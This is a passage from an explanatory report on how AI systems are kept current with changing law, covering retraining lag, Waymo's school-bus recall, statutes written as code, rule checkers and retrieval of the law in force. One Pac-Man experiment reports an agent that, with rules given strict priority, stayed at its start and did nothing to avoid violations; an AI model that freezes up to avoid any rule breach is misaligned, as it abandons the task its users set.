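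A system that has to follow the law in more places must be retrained more often. With four times as many legal changes, the best interval between runs would fall to about 32 days. Each run takes 60 days to release, so the developer would have to start each one before the previous one had reached users.

All these figures are invented. The model assumes that changes arrive at a steady rate and count only if they alter what the system should do. It also assumes that the developer learns of each change on the day it takes effect, that every stale rule costs the same, that every run costs the same, and that every run corrects all the rules it is supposed to correct.

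Real legal changes are less regular. Many take effect on 1 January, as the German tenancy amendment did, so a release timed for the new year could do more good than one at a random point in the cycle. Stale rules also differ greatly in cost, and an expensive one can justify its own training run. If a change arrives just after a freeze, an immediate extra run costs $200,000 and delivers the correction 63 days sooner. This is worthwhile if the stale rule costs more than about $3,200 a day, even without counting the other rules the run would update.

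### The value of notice, and the risk of preparing early

The model covers changes that take effect without notice. With notice, the developer can start work before the commencement date. In the worst case, a change is announced just after a freeze, so the next freeze is T days away and the release follows L days later. A change announced at least T + L days ahead, or 123 days in the example, causes no lag.

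Shorter notice still helps. With 90 days' notice, just under half of the changes would be ready in time, and the rest would be late by 17 days on average.

A version that is ready before a new rule takes effect must not apply that rule early. This may not matter if the new rule is stricter, since a car can lawfully leave cyclists a metre and a half of space before the law requires it. But if a German tenant had followed a legal assistant's advice to object by email in December 2024, her objection would have been invalid. The developer can delay the release until the commencement date, but this is awkward when one version contains several rules with different dates. The developer can also train the system to choose the rule by date, but language models often apply the wrong version of the law, as the Chinese and German tests showed.

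A published rule may also never take effect. Colorado's governor signed the state's first general AI law, SB 24-205, in May 2024. *Colorado's AI Landscape*, a guide by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, reports that the legislature postponed the law's start from February 2026 to 30 June 2026, and that on 14 May 2026 the governor signed SB 26-189, which replaces the old framework entirely from 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls the 2024 law "never implemented".

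Suppose a developer had been preparing a compliance checker for that law. With 60 days between data freeze and release, the developer would have had to freeze the data by 1 May to be ready for 30 June. The governor signed the replacement law two weeks after that freeze date, during the training run. If a version had already been released, its users would have received advice about duties that never came into effect, and removing that advice would have taken another training run.

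The replacement gave businesses 232 days' notice, far more than the 123 in the example, but the state's law department still had to write detailed rules under it. The department published an interim draft on 6 October 2026 and held a public hearing on 26 October, a week before a developer with a 60-day release time would have had to freeze its data. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the final rules would appear only shortly before they applied, and asked for at least twelve months between their publication and the first obligations.

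The Chamber represents businesses that would benefit from a delay, but the dates support this part of its complaint. A developer can start work as soon as a statute appears, but it cannot finish the training examples until it knows the details, so the time it has to finish them may be much shorter than the official notice period.

Preparing early can still be worth the risk. If the work on one rule costs $20,000 and being late would cost $60,000 (60 days at $1,000), starting early costs less on average unless the chance that the rule will be withdrawn exceeds 75%. Postponement does less damage than withdrawal because the developer can keep most of the work. Writing the examples early is usually safer than releasing early.

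### Waymo and the school buses

Companies seldom publish how long they take to correct a legal behaviour. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had to do so after its cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses. Many of the incidents took place in Texas, where drivers must stop for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals and remain stopped. The law had not changed, so the case does not show how quickly Waymo would notice or interpret an amendment, but it does show how long the rest of a correction can take.

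*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, describes a fault introduced by a software update. Waymo's cars had long had a feature that kept them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. As a result, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on while the stop arm was still out. Changing one part of the system had broken a legal behaviour in another, and the checks before release had not caught it.

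Waymo dates the first known event to 22 September, and its cars received 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November. In October its engineers noticed that these events were becoming more frequent, found the cause and wrote a fix. On 30 October a safety committee decided to send out the fix without waiting for the next regular release, and it reached the cars in stages between 5 and 17 November.

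Waymo decided to deploy the correction 38 days after the first known event, and the last car had it 18 days later, for a total of 56 days. Waymo owned all 3,067 cars, could update their software itself and skipped its usual release cycle, so many developers would probably need longer. If the problem had been an amended law, the engineers would have had to interpret the new rule but not search for a cause, because legislatures publish what they change. The filing describes the remedy as a software update that stops the car from prioritizing the bus's progress over staying stopped. It does not mention retraining, so the 56 days may include little or no training time.

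The regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation on 17 October, before the correction was ready, after a press report about a Waymo car that drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta on 22 September (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). On 3 December, it asked Waymo for details of every related change to the system since March 2020, and whether the company believed that its approach complied with each applicable school-bus law (NHTSA, *Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025).

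Waymo's safety board had decided on a recall the day before. All the cars already had the new software, so the recall required no further work on them. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, the company considered the November update sufficient and refused the Austin school district's request to keep its cars away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times. The district had reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software.

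*Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin*, in The Independent, reported that the district had counted 24 violations from the start of the school year to mid-January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes one of them. On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car stopped for a bus that was picking up children. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the same bus.

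This failure differed from the one the November update addressed. The car stopped as the law required, then drove on because a human assistant gave it the wrong answer. To correct this, Waymo would have had to change the assistants' work or the car's reliance on them, as well as the driving software. A later violation therefore does not necessarily show that the update failed.

NHTSA has not yet settled whether the remedy was adequate. On 9 November 2026 it opened a further inquiry into the question, covering 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that, according to NHTSA, most of the incidents occurred after Waymo reported the update complete. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March. Both statements can be true, since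 most of the later incidents may date from the winter and a car can pass a bus without anyone issuing a citation. More than thirteen months after the first known event, NHTSA was still investigating whether Waymo had fully corrected this one behaviour, although the law had not changed in that time.

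## Can the new rule be programmed in directly?

Direct reprogramming means changing an explicit, human-readable rule without retraining the system. It works only if the system contains such a rule. Conventional software does, and so does a trained system to which developers have added a component that holds the rules.

### A statute as a program

In *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (1986), Marek Sergot and colleagues at Imperial College London translated a large part of the British Nationality Act 1981 into Prolog. A Prolog program consists of statements that a conclusion holds if certain conditions hold. Under the Act's first rule, a person born in the United Kingdom after the Act took effect is a British citizen if, at the time, their father or mother was a British citizen or settled in the country.

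To find out whether a child is a citizen, the program looks for a rule with that conclusion and then checks the rule's conditions. A condition can be the conclusion of another rule, so to check whether the mother was a citizen, the program applies the citizenship rules to her. When no rule supplies a fact, such as where the child was born, the program prompts the user for it.

The German tenancy rule can be written in the same way. Before the amendment, one statement covers the form of a tenant's objection:

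```
An objection has the required form if
    it is a document with a handwritten signature.
```

After the amendment there are two, each with a date condition:

```
An objection has the required form if
    the tenant made it before 1 January 2025, and
    it is a document with a handwritten signature.
```

An objection has the required form if
    the tenant made it on or after 1 January 2025, and
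    it is a legible declaration on a durable medium
    that names the tenant.
```

The program now rejects an email sent in December 2024 and accepts one sent in February 2025, no matter when someone asks. The developer can also install the new rule as soon as the legislature publishes it, because the date condition stops the rule from applying early. If the legislature withdraws the amendment before it takes effect, the developer can restore the old text in a minute.

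Programming the new rule in directly removes the need to produce new training examples and retrain the system, but the other steps of an update are still necessary. It also makes testing easier, because the change is confined to a few lines that a lawyer can read.

### Making an amendment touch one place

The change affects just a few lines only if the programmer has kept the rule in one place. Trevor Bench-Capon and Frans Coenen argued in *Isomorphism and Legal Knowledge Based Systems* (1992) that code should therefore mirror the structure of the statute, with each provision represented separately, so that maintainers can find the code that matches an amended section.

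Suppose one section of a statute imposes a reporting duty on companies, a second exempts small firms, and a third defines a small firm as one with fewer than 50 employees. A programmer could combine all three into a single test: a company must report if it has at least 50 employees. The program gives the right answers, but the number 50 soon appears in a dozen such tests, some based on other statutes that happen to use the same figure. When the legislature raises the threshold in the definition to 100, someone has to work out which tests to change. In a program that mirrors the statute, the figure appears once, in the definition, and the other rules refer to it.

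The drawback is that the program copies the statute's structure even where that structure is awkward, and an amending Act that reorganises a whole chapter still requires changes throughout the code. Prakken refers to Bench-Capon and Coenen's method when he asks how developers should write a trained system's specification. The method has the same advantage there, because developers who can find the one entry that an amendment affects can also find the tests and training examples that depend on it.

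Several governments have taken up the idea under the name "rules as code", which means publishing an official machine-readable version of legal rules alongside the text, or drafting the two together. If the government supplies the code, each company no longer has to translate every amendment into code itself.

Catala is a programming language for translating statutes into code. Statutes often state a general rule in one place and its exceptions in others, but most programming languages require the programmer to combine them. According to *Catala* (2021), the paper that introduced it, the language's logic gives some rules priority over others, so the programmer can write each exception where it appears in the statute and keep a one-to-one correspondence between legal paragraphs and code. A compiler produces a version that programmers can translate into the language their own software uses.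 This is meant to avoid the common problem of an organisation's rules existing only in an in-house language that few people can maintain.

The designers also proved mathematically that the scheme for compiling Catala into executable code is correct. The proof can't show that the programmer read the statute correctly, so a lawyer still has to compare the Catala code with the statute, which is easier because their structures match.

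### A rule checker for a trained system

Translating a statute into code is not enough to run a driverless car, because no statute describes how to steer. But developers can have a separate program check the actions a trained system proposes against explicit rules. Neufeld (2022) tested such a program, called a normative supervisor, in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*.

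At every step, the supervisor turns the current facts into logical statements, adds the rules, and passes both to a theorem prover, a program that works out what follows from them. The supervisor then removes the forbidden actions, and the trained system picks the remaining action it rates highest. If every action breaks a rule, the supervisor allows only those that break the rules least.

The logic can represent exceptions and definitions as well as simple prohibitions. Neufeld gives the example of a rule against proceeding at a red light, with permission to turn right if it is safe. To apply these, the supervisor also needs a statement that turning right counts as proceeding, and perhaps another that moving within a metre of another object counts as unsafe. If a city ended right turns on red, a developer could delete the line that grants the permission.

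Neufeld's experiment used a small version of the arcade game Pac-Man, on a grid of 15 squares with one ghost. Pac-Man gains 500 points for eating all the food and loses 500 if the ghost catches him. Eating a special pellet turns the ghost blue and lets him eat it for another 200 points. The rules forbade eating the ghost indirectly: Pac-Man must be benevolent, eating a person is not benevolent, and eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person.

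One agent learned to play without the rules. Others received a penalty during training each time the theorem prover found that a move broke a rule. Neufeld used two methods for weighing penalties against points, and both produced the same behaviour. Each agent trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000 test games, with and without the supervisor.

| Agent | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
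|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the rules, no supervisor | 68.5% | 442 | 0.85 |
| Trained without the rules, supervisor added | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Trained with the rules, no supervisor | 82.0% | 434 | 0.14 |
| Trained with the rules, supervisor added | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

The supervisor enforced the rule immediately and completely on an agent that had never encountered it, but the agent then played badly. It lost about 170 points a game because it could no longer eat the ghost, which was unavoidable, and about another 220 because it lost more games. The agent had learned a way of playing in which it could eat the ghost. When the supervisor blocked that move, the agent took its next choice without having learned how to win under the new rule.

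Neufeld compares this to a car on a road that leads through private property. A checker that stops the car at the boundary keeps it lawful, but the car then has to turn round and find another route. A car that had learned about the boundary would have chosen a different road at the start.

Training alone did not fully solve the problem either, since the agent trained with the rules still ate a ghost in roughly one game in seven. Only the agent that was both trained and supervised played well and complied almost perfectly. It ate one ghost in 1,000 games, by accident, when the two collided just as Pac-Man swallowed the special pellet.

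The loss of skill was specific to the small grid, however. Neufeld also tested a larger maze with two ghosts, where the agent trained without the rules won 90.8% of its games on its own and 91.1% with the supervisor. Its score fell from 1,546 to 1,216, about what it would lose by forgoing the points for both ghosts if they were worth 200 each there too. A new rule therefore disrupts a trained system less when the system already has a good lawful alternative. A driverless car told to leave cyclists more room can usually slow down and wait, but a delivery robot banned from pavements may have no other way to reach the door.

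In the larger maze, the supervisor could not prevent every violation, because Pac-Man sometimes got trapped between two edible ghosts and had to eat one. Training with the rules helped him avoid such positions. But one training method, which gave the rules strict priority over points, failed completely in this maze. Pac-Man stayed at his starting position, where he could not break any rules.

### When the amendment draws a new distinction

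Neufeld then changed the law in the larger maze with a new rule that permitted Pac-Man to eat the blue ghost but still protected the orange one. The table shows how many times Pac-Man ate each ghost per game, on average, under the new rule.

| Agent | Blue ghosts | Orange ghosts |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without the rules, supervisor added | 0.83 | 0 |
| Trained with the new rules, original inputs | 0.018 | 0.017 |
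| Trained with the new rules, inputs separate the colours | 0.81 | 0.020 |

The supervisor applied the permission at once, but the agent trained with the amended rules behaved as if nothing had changed. Its inputs gave only the number of nearby ghosts, not their colour, so more training would not have helped. Neufeld had to redesign the inputs first, and warns that doing this by hand may be unworkable in complicated settings.

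Real amendments can create the same difficulty. A checker can apply a new distinction only if the system has the information that distinction depends on. If a legislature sets a larger passing distance for children on bicycles than for adults, a car whose sensors report only "cyclist" cannot follow the rule, whether its developers retrain it or write the rule into a checker.

The supervised agent also had an advantage in this test because it had trained without any rules and had already learned to eat ghosts. The permission only stopped the supervisor from blocking it. Neufeld did not test the new permission on an agent that combined rule-based training with the supervisor, the combination that had worked best before. Such an agent would probably have gone on avoiding blue ghosts after the supervisor allowed it to eat them, because its training had penalised eating them. A checker can impose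 a stricter rule on a trained system immediately, though the system may then perform worse. When the law becomes more lenient, the checker can stop blocking the newly permitted act, but the system keeps its learned tendency to avoid that act until the developer retrains it.

The Pac-Man experiment is several years old and used a very simple world. The judge in Alcaraz's more recent taxi thesis is a similar checker, but once it is removed before deployment, the rules can no longer be changed quickly this way.

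### What resists being written as a rule

Many legal terms are too open-ended for a program to apply. McLachlan, Neil and colleagues (2021), in *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law*, contrast two kinds of motoring law that a self-driving car has to comply with. Rules for manufacturers, such as the technical standards for brakes, are precise and fairly easy to translate into code. Rules for drivers use terms such as "reasonable care and attention", which can cover unforeseen circumstances, but applying them requires knowledge of the physical and social world.

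Prakken describes an early Google car that had this problem. Google had capped its speed at 25 miles an hour for safety on roads with a limit of 35, and the police stopped it for driving at 24 with a long queue of traffic behind it. The cap was simple to program, but California's law forbids driving so slowly as to block "the normal and reasonable movement of traffic", except where safety requires it, and whether this ban applies depends on the road, the traffic and the reason for driving slowly.

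Other rules make little sense for a machine. Britain's Highway Code tells drivers to use all their mirrors effectively, but an automated car's sensors can detect what is behind it without mirrors. Drivers must also make sure that children's seat belts are fastened. McLachlan and colleagues point out that once there is no driver, the legislature has to decide who takes over this duty, and until it does, a developer can only guess what to program.

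An AI system that can consult a person could leave open-ended terms to them, as benefit offices do. Even when there is nobody to ask, these terms often don't prevent a developer from encoding an amendment, because legislatures often change the parts that are easy to encode, such as deadlines, amounts and requirements of form. For example, "reasonable care" can stay in a statute for decades while the speed limit changes several times. A developer could put the speed limit in explicit code and let the trained system judge what is reasonable.

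Exceptions that nobody has written down are harder to handle, as in *Riggs v. Palmer*, where a grandson killed his grandfather and then claimed his inheritance. Most American states have since passed laws that stop killers from inheriting, so a program can now include that exception, but this doesn't help with other exceptions that are still unwritten.

Prakken's analysis suggests that this problem may be less serious for a car than for a court, because courts see the disputed cases, whereas an autonomous system mostly handles standard, mundane ones. However, he observes that people sometimes break a rule in ways that others accept, for example by driving slightly above the limit when the rest of the traffic does so. He therefore thinks that legal rules should guide an autonomous system's behaviour without determining it completely. A strict checker does not allow this flexibility, and whether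 it should is a question for the legislature or the regulator as much as for the engineer.

Legal reasoning on board the car may also be too slow. McLachlan and colleagues argue that it would take too much computing power for split-second decisions, and they prefer to give engineers tools that represent the law for use while designing the car. How much computing power this takes depends on the logic. The time Neufeld's logic needs grows only in proportion to the size of the rule set, and her Pac-Man tests ran on a laptop, but a busy junction involves far more facts than that game.

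Another obstacle is the labour of encoding. Prakken describes having to collect large amounts of knowledge and put it into a form that a program can use as a major barrier to the practical use of such systems in law. Language models may lower this barrier. *A Path Towards Legal Autonomy* (Constant, Westermann and colleagues, 2024) proposes using language models to extract legal information and expert systems, which apply explicit rules, to compute with it. A model can make mistakes in this translation, for example by reproducing an older version of the provision from its training data. But a lawyer can compare the resulting text with the statute, paragraph by paragraph, before anyone relies on it, which nobody can do with a model's weights.

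### Explicit rules in old software

Governments can also be late to implement reforms in their rule-based tax and benefit systems. For example, the Dutch tax on savings and investments, known as box 3, charged people on an assumed return, whatever they had actually earned. On 24 December 2021 the Supreme Court held that the rules then in force violated the rights of taxpayers whose actual returns were lower. The government planned a tax on actual returns from 2025, then postponed it repeatedly, and by early 2026 the intended start was 2028. The tax authority's ageing computer systems were one reason, although designing the new tax and getting it through parliament also took time.

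Changing the assumed percentage would have required only a small change to the program. A tax on actual returns needs a different calculation and information about each taxpayer's investments that the old tax did not require. Similarly, the new rule in the Pac-Man maze needed inputs that separated the colours of the ghosts. Direct reprogramming can take minutes when a reform only replaces a figure or a date. If the reform requires new facts, the developer has to find a source for them and connect it to the system, which can take years when the system is old and its code does not mirror the statute.

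### Law issued as data

A system can also obtain the changing part of a rule from the authority that makes it. A car that has learned to obey whatever speed limit its map shows does not need retraining when a council lowers the limit on one street, as long as the council publishes the new limit in a form the map can use. The developer trains the car on many different limits, and the car takes the current limit as an input instead of learning it.

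In Britain, local authorities set speed limits, one-way streets, parking restrictions and road closures through traffic regulation orders, which are usually paper documents. A 2018 Department for Transport study, cited in the department's *Digital Traffic Regulation Orders*, found that the data was difficult and slow to process, that it had no central source, and that private companies had to collect it by hand. The department has since built a central database of digital orders, which its guidance *Digital traffic regulation orders D-TRO service* (2025) describes as free for anyone to use.

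Authorities do not yet have to contribute information. Section 93 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets a minister require this by regulation if the minister considers that the information will help automated vehicles or other driving equipment take account of the orders. The regulations must specify who receives the information, when, and in what form. They may refer to a technical standard "as it exists from time to time", so ministers need not amend them whenever the standard changes. The Act sets no deadline of its own for publishing an order.

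The regulations have taken longer than planned. Kendall (2025) reported in a presentation that the consultation on a draft had closed on 21 March and that the final version was due later that year. At the end of September 2026, AppyWay's *Everything UK councils need on Digital Traffic Regulation Orders* still listed the regulations as awaiting a vote in Parliament, after which councils would have about 12 weeks to comply. Causeway, which like AppyWay sells councils software for these orders, thinks the regulations might not appear until spring 2027 and expects them to cover only new and changed orders at first.

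Causeway counts around 130,000 orders from 200 authorities in the database. Causeway also estimates that authorities make hundreds of thousands of orders every year, so a car that relied on the database alone would miss many restrictions. The department acknowledges that its data format does not cover every kind of order.

The digital version is also only an extract, and the signed or sealed order remains the law. If a council lowers a limit to 20 miles an hour but the database still shows 30, a car that follows the database will break the law. Developers would still want the car to read road signs and follow the lower limit when the two differ.

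California issues some temporary rules directly to the companies that run driverless cars. Regulations announced in the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) let local emergency officials declare a zone that driverless cars may not enter, for example around a fire. The company must instruct its fleet to leave or avoid the area within two minutes of receiving the message, though the cars may need longer to get out. A company whose cars violate the restriction may face limits on its permit or a suspension. Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* reports that the emergency provisions have been in force since 1 July 2026.

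Each message also includes the rule's expiry. An earlier draft of the regulations would have kept a zone closed until the agency that issued the message authorised travel again. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the definition now follows the state's Vehicle Code, so a zone lasts for the period the official first sets, plus any extension. Cars can therefore return without a second message, and a forgotten zone doesn't stay closed indefinitely. The location can still need interpretation, because California DMV's *Express Terms*, the draft text of the regulations, allows officials to identify it by a street address or an intersection as well as by coordinates.

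Two minutes is far less than the 56 days Waymo took to correct its cars' behaviour around school buses. The difference comes mainly from what has to change. A car that can already plan a route around a closed street needs only the zone's location and end time. If an official instead ordered cars to follow a police officer's hand signals through the zone, a car that had never learned to read them could not comply, however quickly the message arrived.

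## Can a system look up the current law each time it acts?

A third option is for the system to read the law when it needs it. Training teaches the model the general skill of reading a rule and applying it to facts, and each task includes the rules as text. When a legislature amends a statute, somebody replaces the text without changing the model's weights.

Unlike direct reprogramming, looking up the statute's text doesn't require anyone to translate it into code, so open-ended terms such as "reasonable care" can stay in words. The text also supplies the rule itself, whereas a database of speed limits only fills in a value for a rule the car already follows.

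### Retrieving the version in force

Prior and colleagues built the version-filtered retrieval system whose scores appeared earlier. It would handle their question about the German tenant's emailed objection of February 2025 as follows:

1. **Find the fact date.** A simple text pattern picks a date out of the question, in this case one in February 2025.
2. **Identify the statute.** The language model reads the question and names the Civil Code.
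3. **Drop the versions not in force.** The database holds each version of every provision with its dates. The version of section 574b that required writing ended with 2024, so the program removes it and keeps the one that requires text form.
4. **Select provisions.** The program picks out the few provisions that seem to bear on the question.
5. **Answer.** The model receives the full text of those provisions along with the question, and concludes that the email was valid.

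Prior and colleagues tried two methods for the fourth step. In one, a program converts the question and the provisions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and picks the six passages closest to the question. In the other, the model reads the statute's table of contents and chooses from it.

Both methods could miss section 126b, which defines text form and which the answer also depends on. It is in the general part of the Code and doesn't mention tenants, so a search for similar passages might not find it. A model choosing from the table of contents has not yet read section 574b, so if it learned the old rule in training, it might pick the section on written form instead.

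When Prior and colleagues removed the date filter for some of the questions, accuracy fell substantially. The old and new versions of section 574b are nearly identical, so a search by meaning can hardly tell them apart. Language models that rank search results are also biased towards text that looks newer. Prior and colleagues cite an experiment by Fang and others, who attached invented publication dates to passages without changing the content. The models ranked the passages with later dates higher.

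With this design, the update lag depends mainly on how quickly someone updates the collection of legal texts (the corpus). In the invented retraining example, a relevant change arrived every ten days and about nine rules were stale on average. If an operator refreshed the corpus daily and needed one more day to check each new text, the same formula would give 0.1 × (0.5 + 1), or 0.15 stale rules. When a change is announced before it takes effect, the lag can fall to zero, because the operator can load the new version early and the filter works like the date condition in a program.

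### When one date is not enough

A text pattern can find the dates in a question, but it cannot identify which one is legally decisive. Suppose a landlord gives notice on 10 December 2024 and the tenant objects by email on 10 January 2025. If the program picks the December date, the filter keeps the old version of section 574b, and the model will classify a valid objection as void. The January date gives the right rule for the objection but could give the wrong one for the notice if the legislature had changed that rule too. A more careful system would determine the relevant date for each provision separately.

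Transitional provisions are a further difficulty. Germany puts many of the ones for its Civil Code in a separate introductory act, so a system that picks one statute per question would miss them if it picked the Civil Code.

Prior and colleagues found that, even with retrieval, it was somewhat harder to combine several older provisions that had changed at different times. With the similarity search, ChatGPT-5.2's average mark for its conclusions fell from 0.73 to 0.60. The other combinations of model and method showed no statistically significant drop.

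ChatGPT-5.2 also refused more often with retrieval than without. On the 113 questions about a single older provision, it refused once when answering from memory and 11 or 15 times with retrieval, depending on the retrieval method. It had instructions to refuse if the texts were insufficient, so the most likely explanation is that the search missed a provision it needed.

### Searching a whole legal code

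A tenant's question usually concerns a few provisions, but a company that wants to comply with the law has to find every provision that applies to it. The U.S. Code has more than 32 million words, too many for a model to read before each action.

*What Is the Law?* (Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for such searches called the Statutory Research Assistant, or STARA. It first splits a legal code into small pieces and adds the context needed to understand each one: the headings above it, the definitions of its terms, and the opening words of any list it belongs to. For example, one list item in the U.S. Code begins "Any efficiencies or cost savings achieved". The item makes sense only with the list's opening words, which require the President to send Congress a reorganisation plan covering the items that follow.

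The user then describes what to look for, and a language model turns the description into detailed criteria. A keyword filter narrows the code to several thousand candidates, and the model judges each one.

In a search for federal crimes, STARA found 1,983 provisions, over 500 more than the most complete earlier list, and missed 0.2% of those already known. About 98% of its results were correct. The figure was 58% with just the bare text and basic instructions. Better instructions raised it to 76%, and the added context raised it to about 98%.

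STARA's operator updates it by replacing the corpus, and Prior and colleagues point out that the underlying model needs no retraining. Surani and colleagues used STARA to list San Francisco's city commissions, which took 20 minutes and $0.86 of computing. They estimated that the same job would take a person at least eight hours and cost about $3,000. At STARA's price, a company could repeat its search after every amendment.

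A current corpus can still contain expired rules. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested STARA on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance in the American states. In answer to a question about how states calculate weekly benefits, STARA reported that Michigan uses a percentage of the average after-tax weekly wage, but that formula applies only to benefit years that began before October 2000. Michigan's code still includes it for historical reference. A version filter would not have removed it, because the section is in force and only the rule inside it has expired. The model has to check the date in the text. The question also contributed to the error, because it did not specify whether expired rules counted.

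STARA answered 83% of the questions correctly, against 64% for a commercial tool from LexisNexis and 58% for one from Westlaw. The answer key came from a survey that takes government lawyers more than six months to compile. Of STARA's 181 apparent false alarms, 135 turned out to be laws the lawyers had missed, and correcting for this raised its score to 92%. Afane and colleagues did not make this correction for the commercial tools, so only the uncorrected figures are comparable. Some of the researchers had helped build STARA.

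In this test STARA searched only statutes, so it missed rules in states such as Utah and Oregon, where regulations or policy documents determine whether an unemployed person may look for part-time work. It would also have missed an amendment to one of those documents. *Frequently Asked Questions*, published by RegLab, the Stanford laboratory that developed STARA, says the system now covers texts including federal regulations and the codes of all fifty states.

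### Judging conduct against a supplied policy

A system can also judge conduct against rules it receives as text. Companies already use guard models this way to check what users write and what AI systems do. The rules are usually a company's own policies, but the same method could work with a statute.

An ordinary guard model is a classifier. Its developers label thousands of examples as acceptable or not, and the classifier learns to tell them apart without being given the policy behind the labels, so a new policy requires new labels and new training. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two downloadable models that instead take the developer's written policy along with the content and return a verdict with their reasoning. The developer can change the policy by editing the text.

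OpenAI developed this approach for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. The company reports that it can change policies in its running products faster than it could retrain a classifier. In March 2026 it published ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026)). A regulator could distribute a new rule to many companies in the same way.

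The ability to apply a policy still comes from training. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its verdicts matched those of human experts. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) shows the effect of such training. In one test, a model received several policies at once and passed only if it judged the content correctly under all of them. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model passed 46.3% of the time, compared with 32.5% for the general-purpose model OpenAI made it from and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner.

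OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than a model that reads the policy. Reading the policy each time also takes a lot of computing. In some launches, safety reasoning took up to 16% of the total, although OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to decide what needs a closer look. A company could use a model that reads the policy from the day a law takes effect, and train a classifier once it has collected enough examples.

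Statutes are full of exceptions, which models have trouble applying. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots, each with a written policy, and asked which rules the chatbot had broken. At the easiest level, the rules were independent. The next level added exceptions and conditional requirements, and the hardest rewrote everything using invented concepts that could not have appeared in any model's training data. The table shows how often a model named exactly the right set of broken rules.

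| Model | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | With invented concepts too |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

This standard is severe because a single mistake meant failure, and a policy contained between 16 and 33 rules on average, about six of which the chatbot had broken. A system that only has to decide whether one action is lawful should do better. The middle column is probably closest to ordinary legislation, since most amendments use familiar words.

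Much of the difficulty was working out which rules affected one another. When Zhang and colleagues asked about one rule at a time and supplied the relevant context, gpt-oss-safeguard's score at the middle level rose from 2.0% to 42.3%. Developers could therefore gain a lot by linking each rule to its exceptions beforehand, much as STARA attaches definitions. More reasoning also helped GPT-5.5, mainly at the hardest level.

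Newer guard models are trained specifically to handle changes of policy. For *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) recorded what AI agents had done, then changed permissions, thresholds or exceptions in the policy but kept the recorded actions the same. The model had to learn that the same action can be allowed under one policy and forbidden under another. One version of AdaGuard judged 89.3% of cases correctly on the researchers' own test, but only 71.8% on an outside test called DynaBench. An older model, DynaGuard, scored 64.1% on AdaGuard's test and 80.1% on DynaBench, which DynaGuard's own developers had created. The ability to apply one kind of policy evidently carries over only partly to another, and a new statute may differ from anything in the training data.

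### Remembered law against supplied law

A model may fall back on the version of a law it learned in training even when the prompt contains the current text. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023) tested this in *BLT* with the U.S. Code, which is certainly in language models' training data. They made a small change to a provision, such as raising a number by one or replacing "and" with "or", then pasted the altered text into the prompt and asked for the exact wording.

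In a later round of 1,000 such prompts, GPT-4-turbo returned the original wording 44 times, Claude 2.1 17 times, GPT-4o 10 times, and a Google model 4 times. These are small percentages, but the task was only to copy a passage from the prompt. A lawyer who pasted in a new statute would have had no warning that the answer came from the old one. Fine-tuning on similar exercises solved the problem in this narrow form, raising the older GPT-3.5-turbo's score from 56% to 100% on the test questions about altered provisions.

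Those models are long out of date, and more recent results are better. In the French tax test described earlier, models got nearly every answer right when given the correct version of the code. So for plain questions about a rate or a deadline, models now seem to follow the supplied text over their memory nearly always.

Repeals are harder, because there may be no new rule to replace the old one. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) reports the nearest test. The researchers took content that broke one or more rules in a policy, removed only those rules, and checked whether the model now accepted the content. A small general-purpose model, Qwen3-4B, correctly changed its verdict 64% of the time, and a version that reasons before answering did so 82% of the time. DynaGuard-8B did so only 36% of the time, although its developers had trained it specifically to apply supplied policies. Its accuracy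 also fell by more than seven points when the researchers only reordered the rules, so it apparently relied on a rule's position as well as its content.

These models were small and the policies were not statutes, but the result matters when a legislature legalises something. A guard model that reads its policy may keep enforcing a rule after it has been removed from that policy, whereas the rule checker in the Pac-Man experiment could stop enforcing a repealed rule at once.

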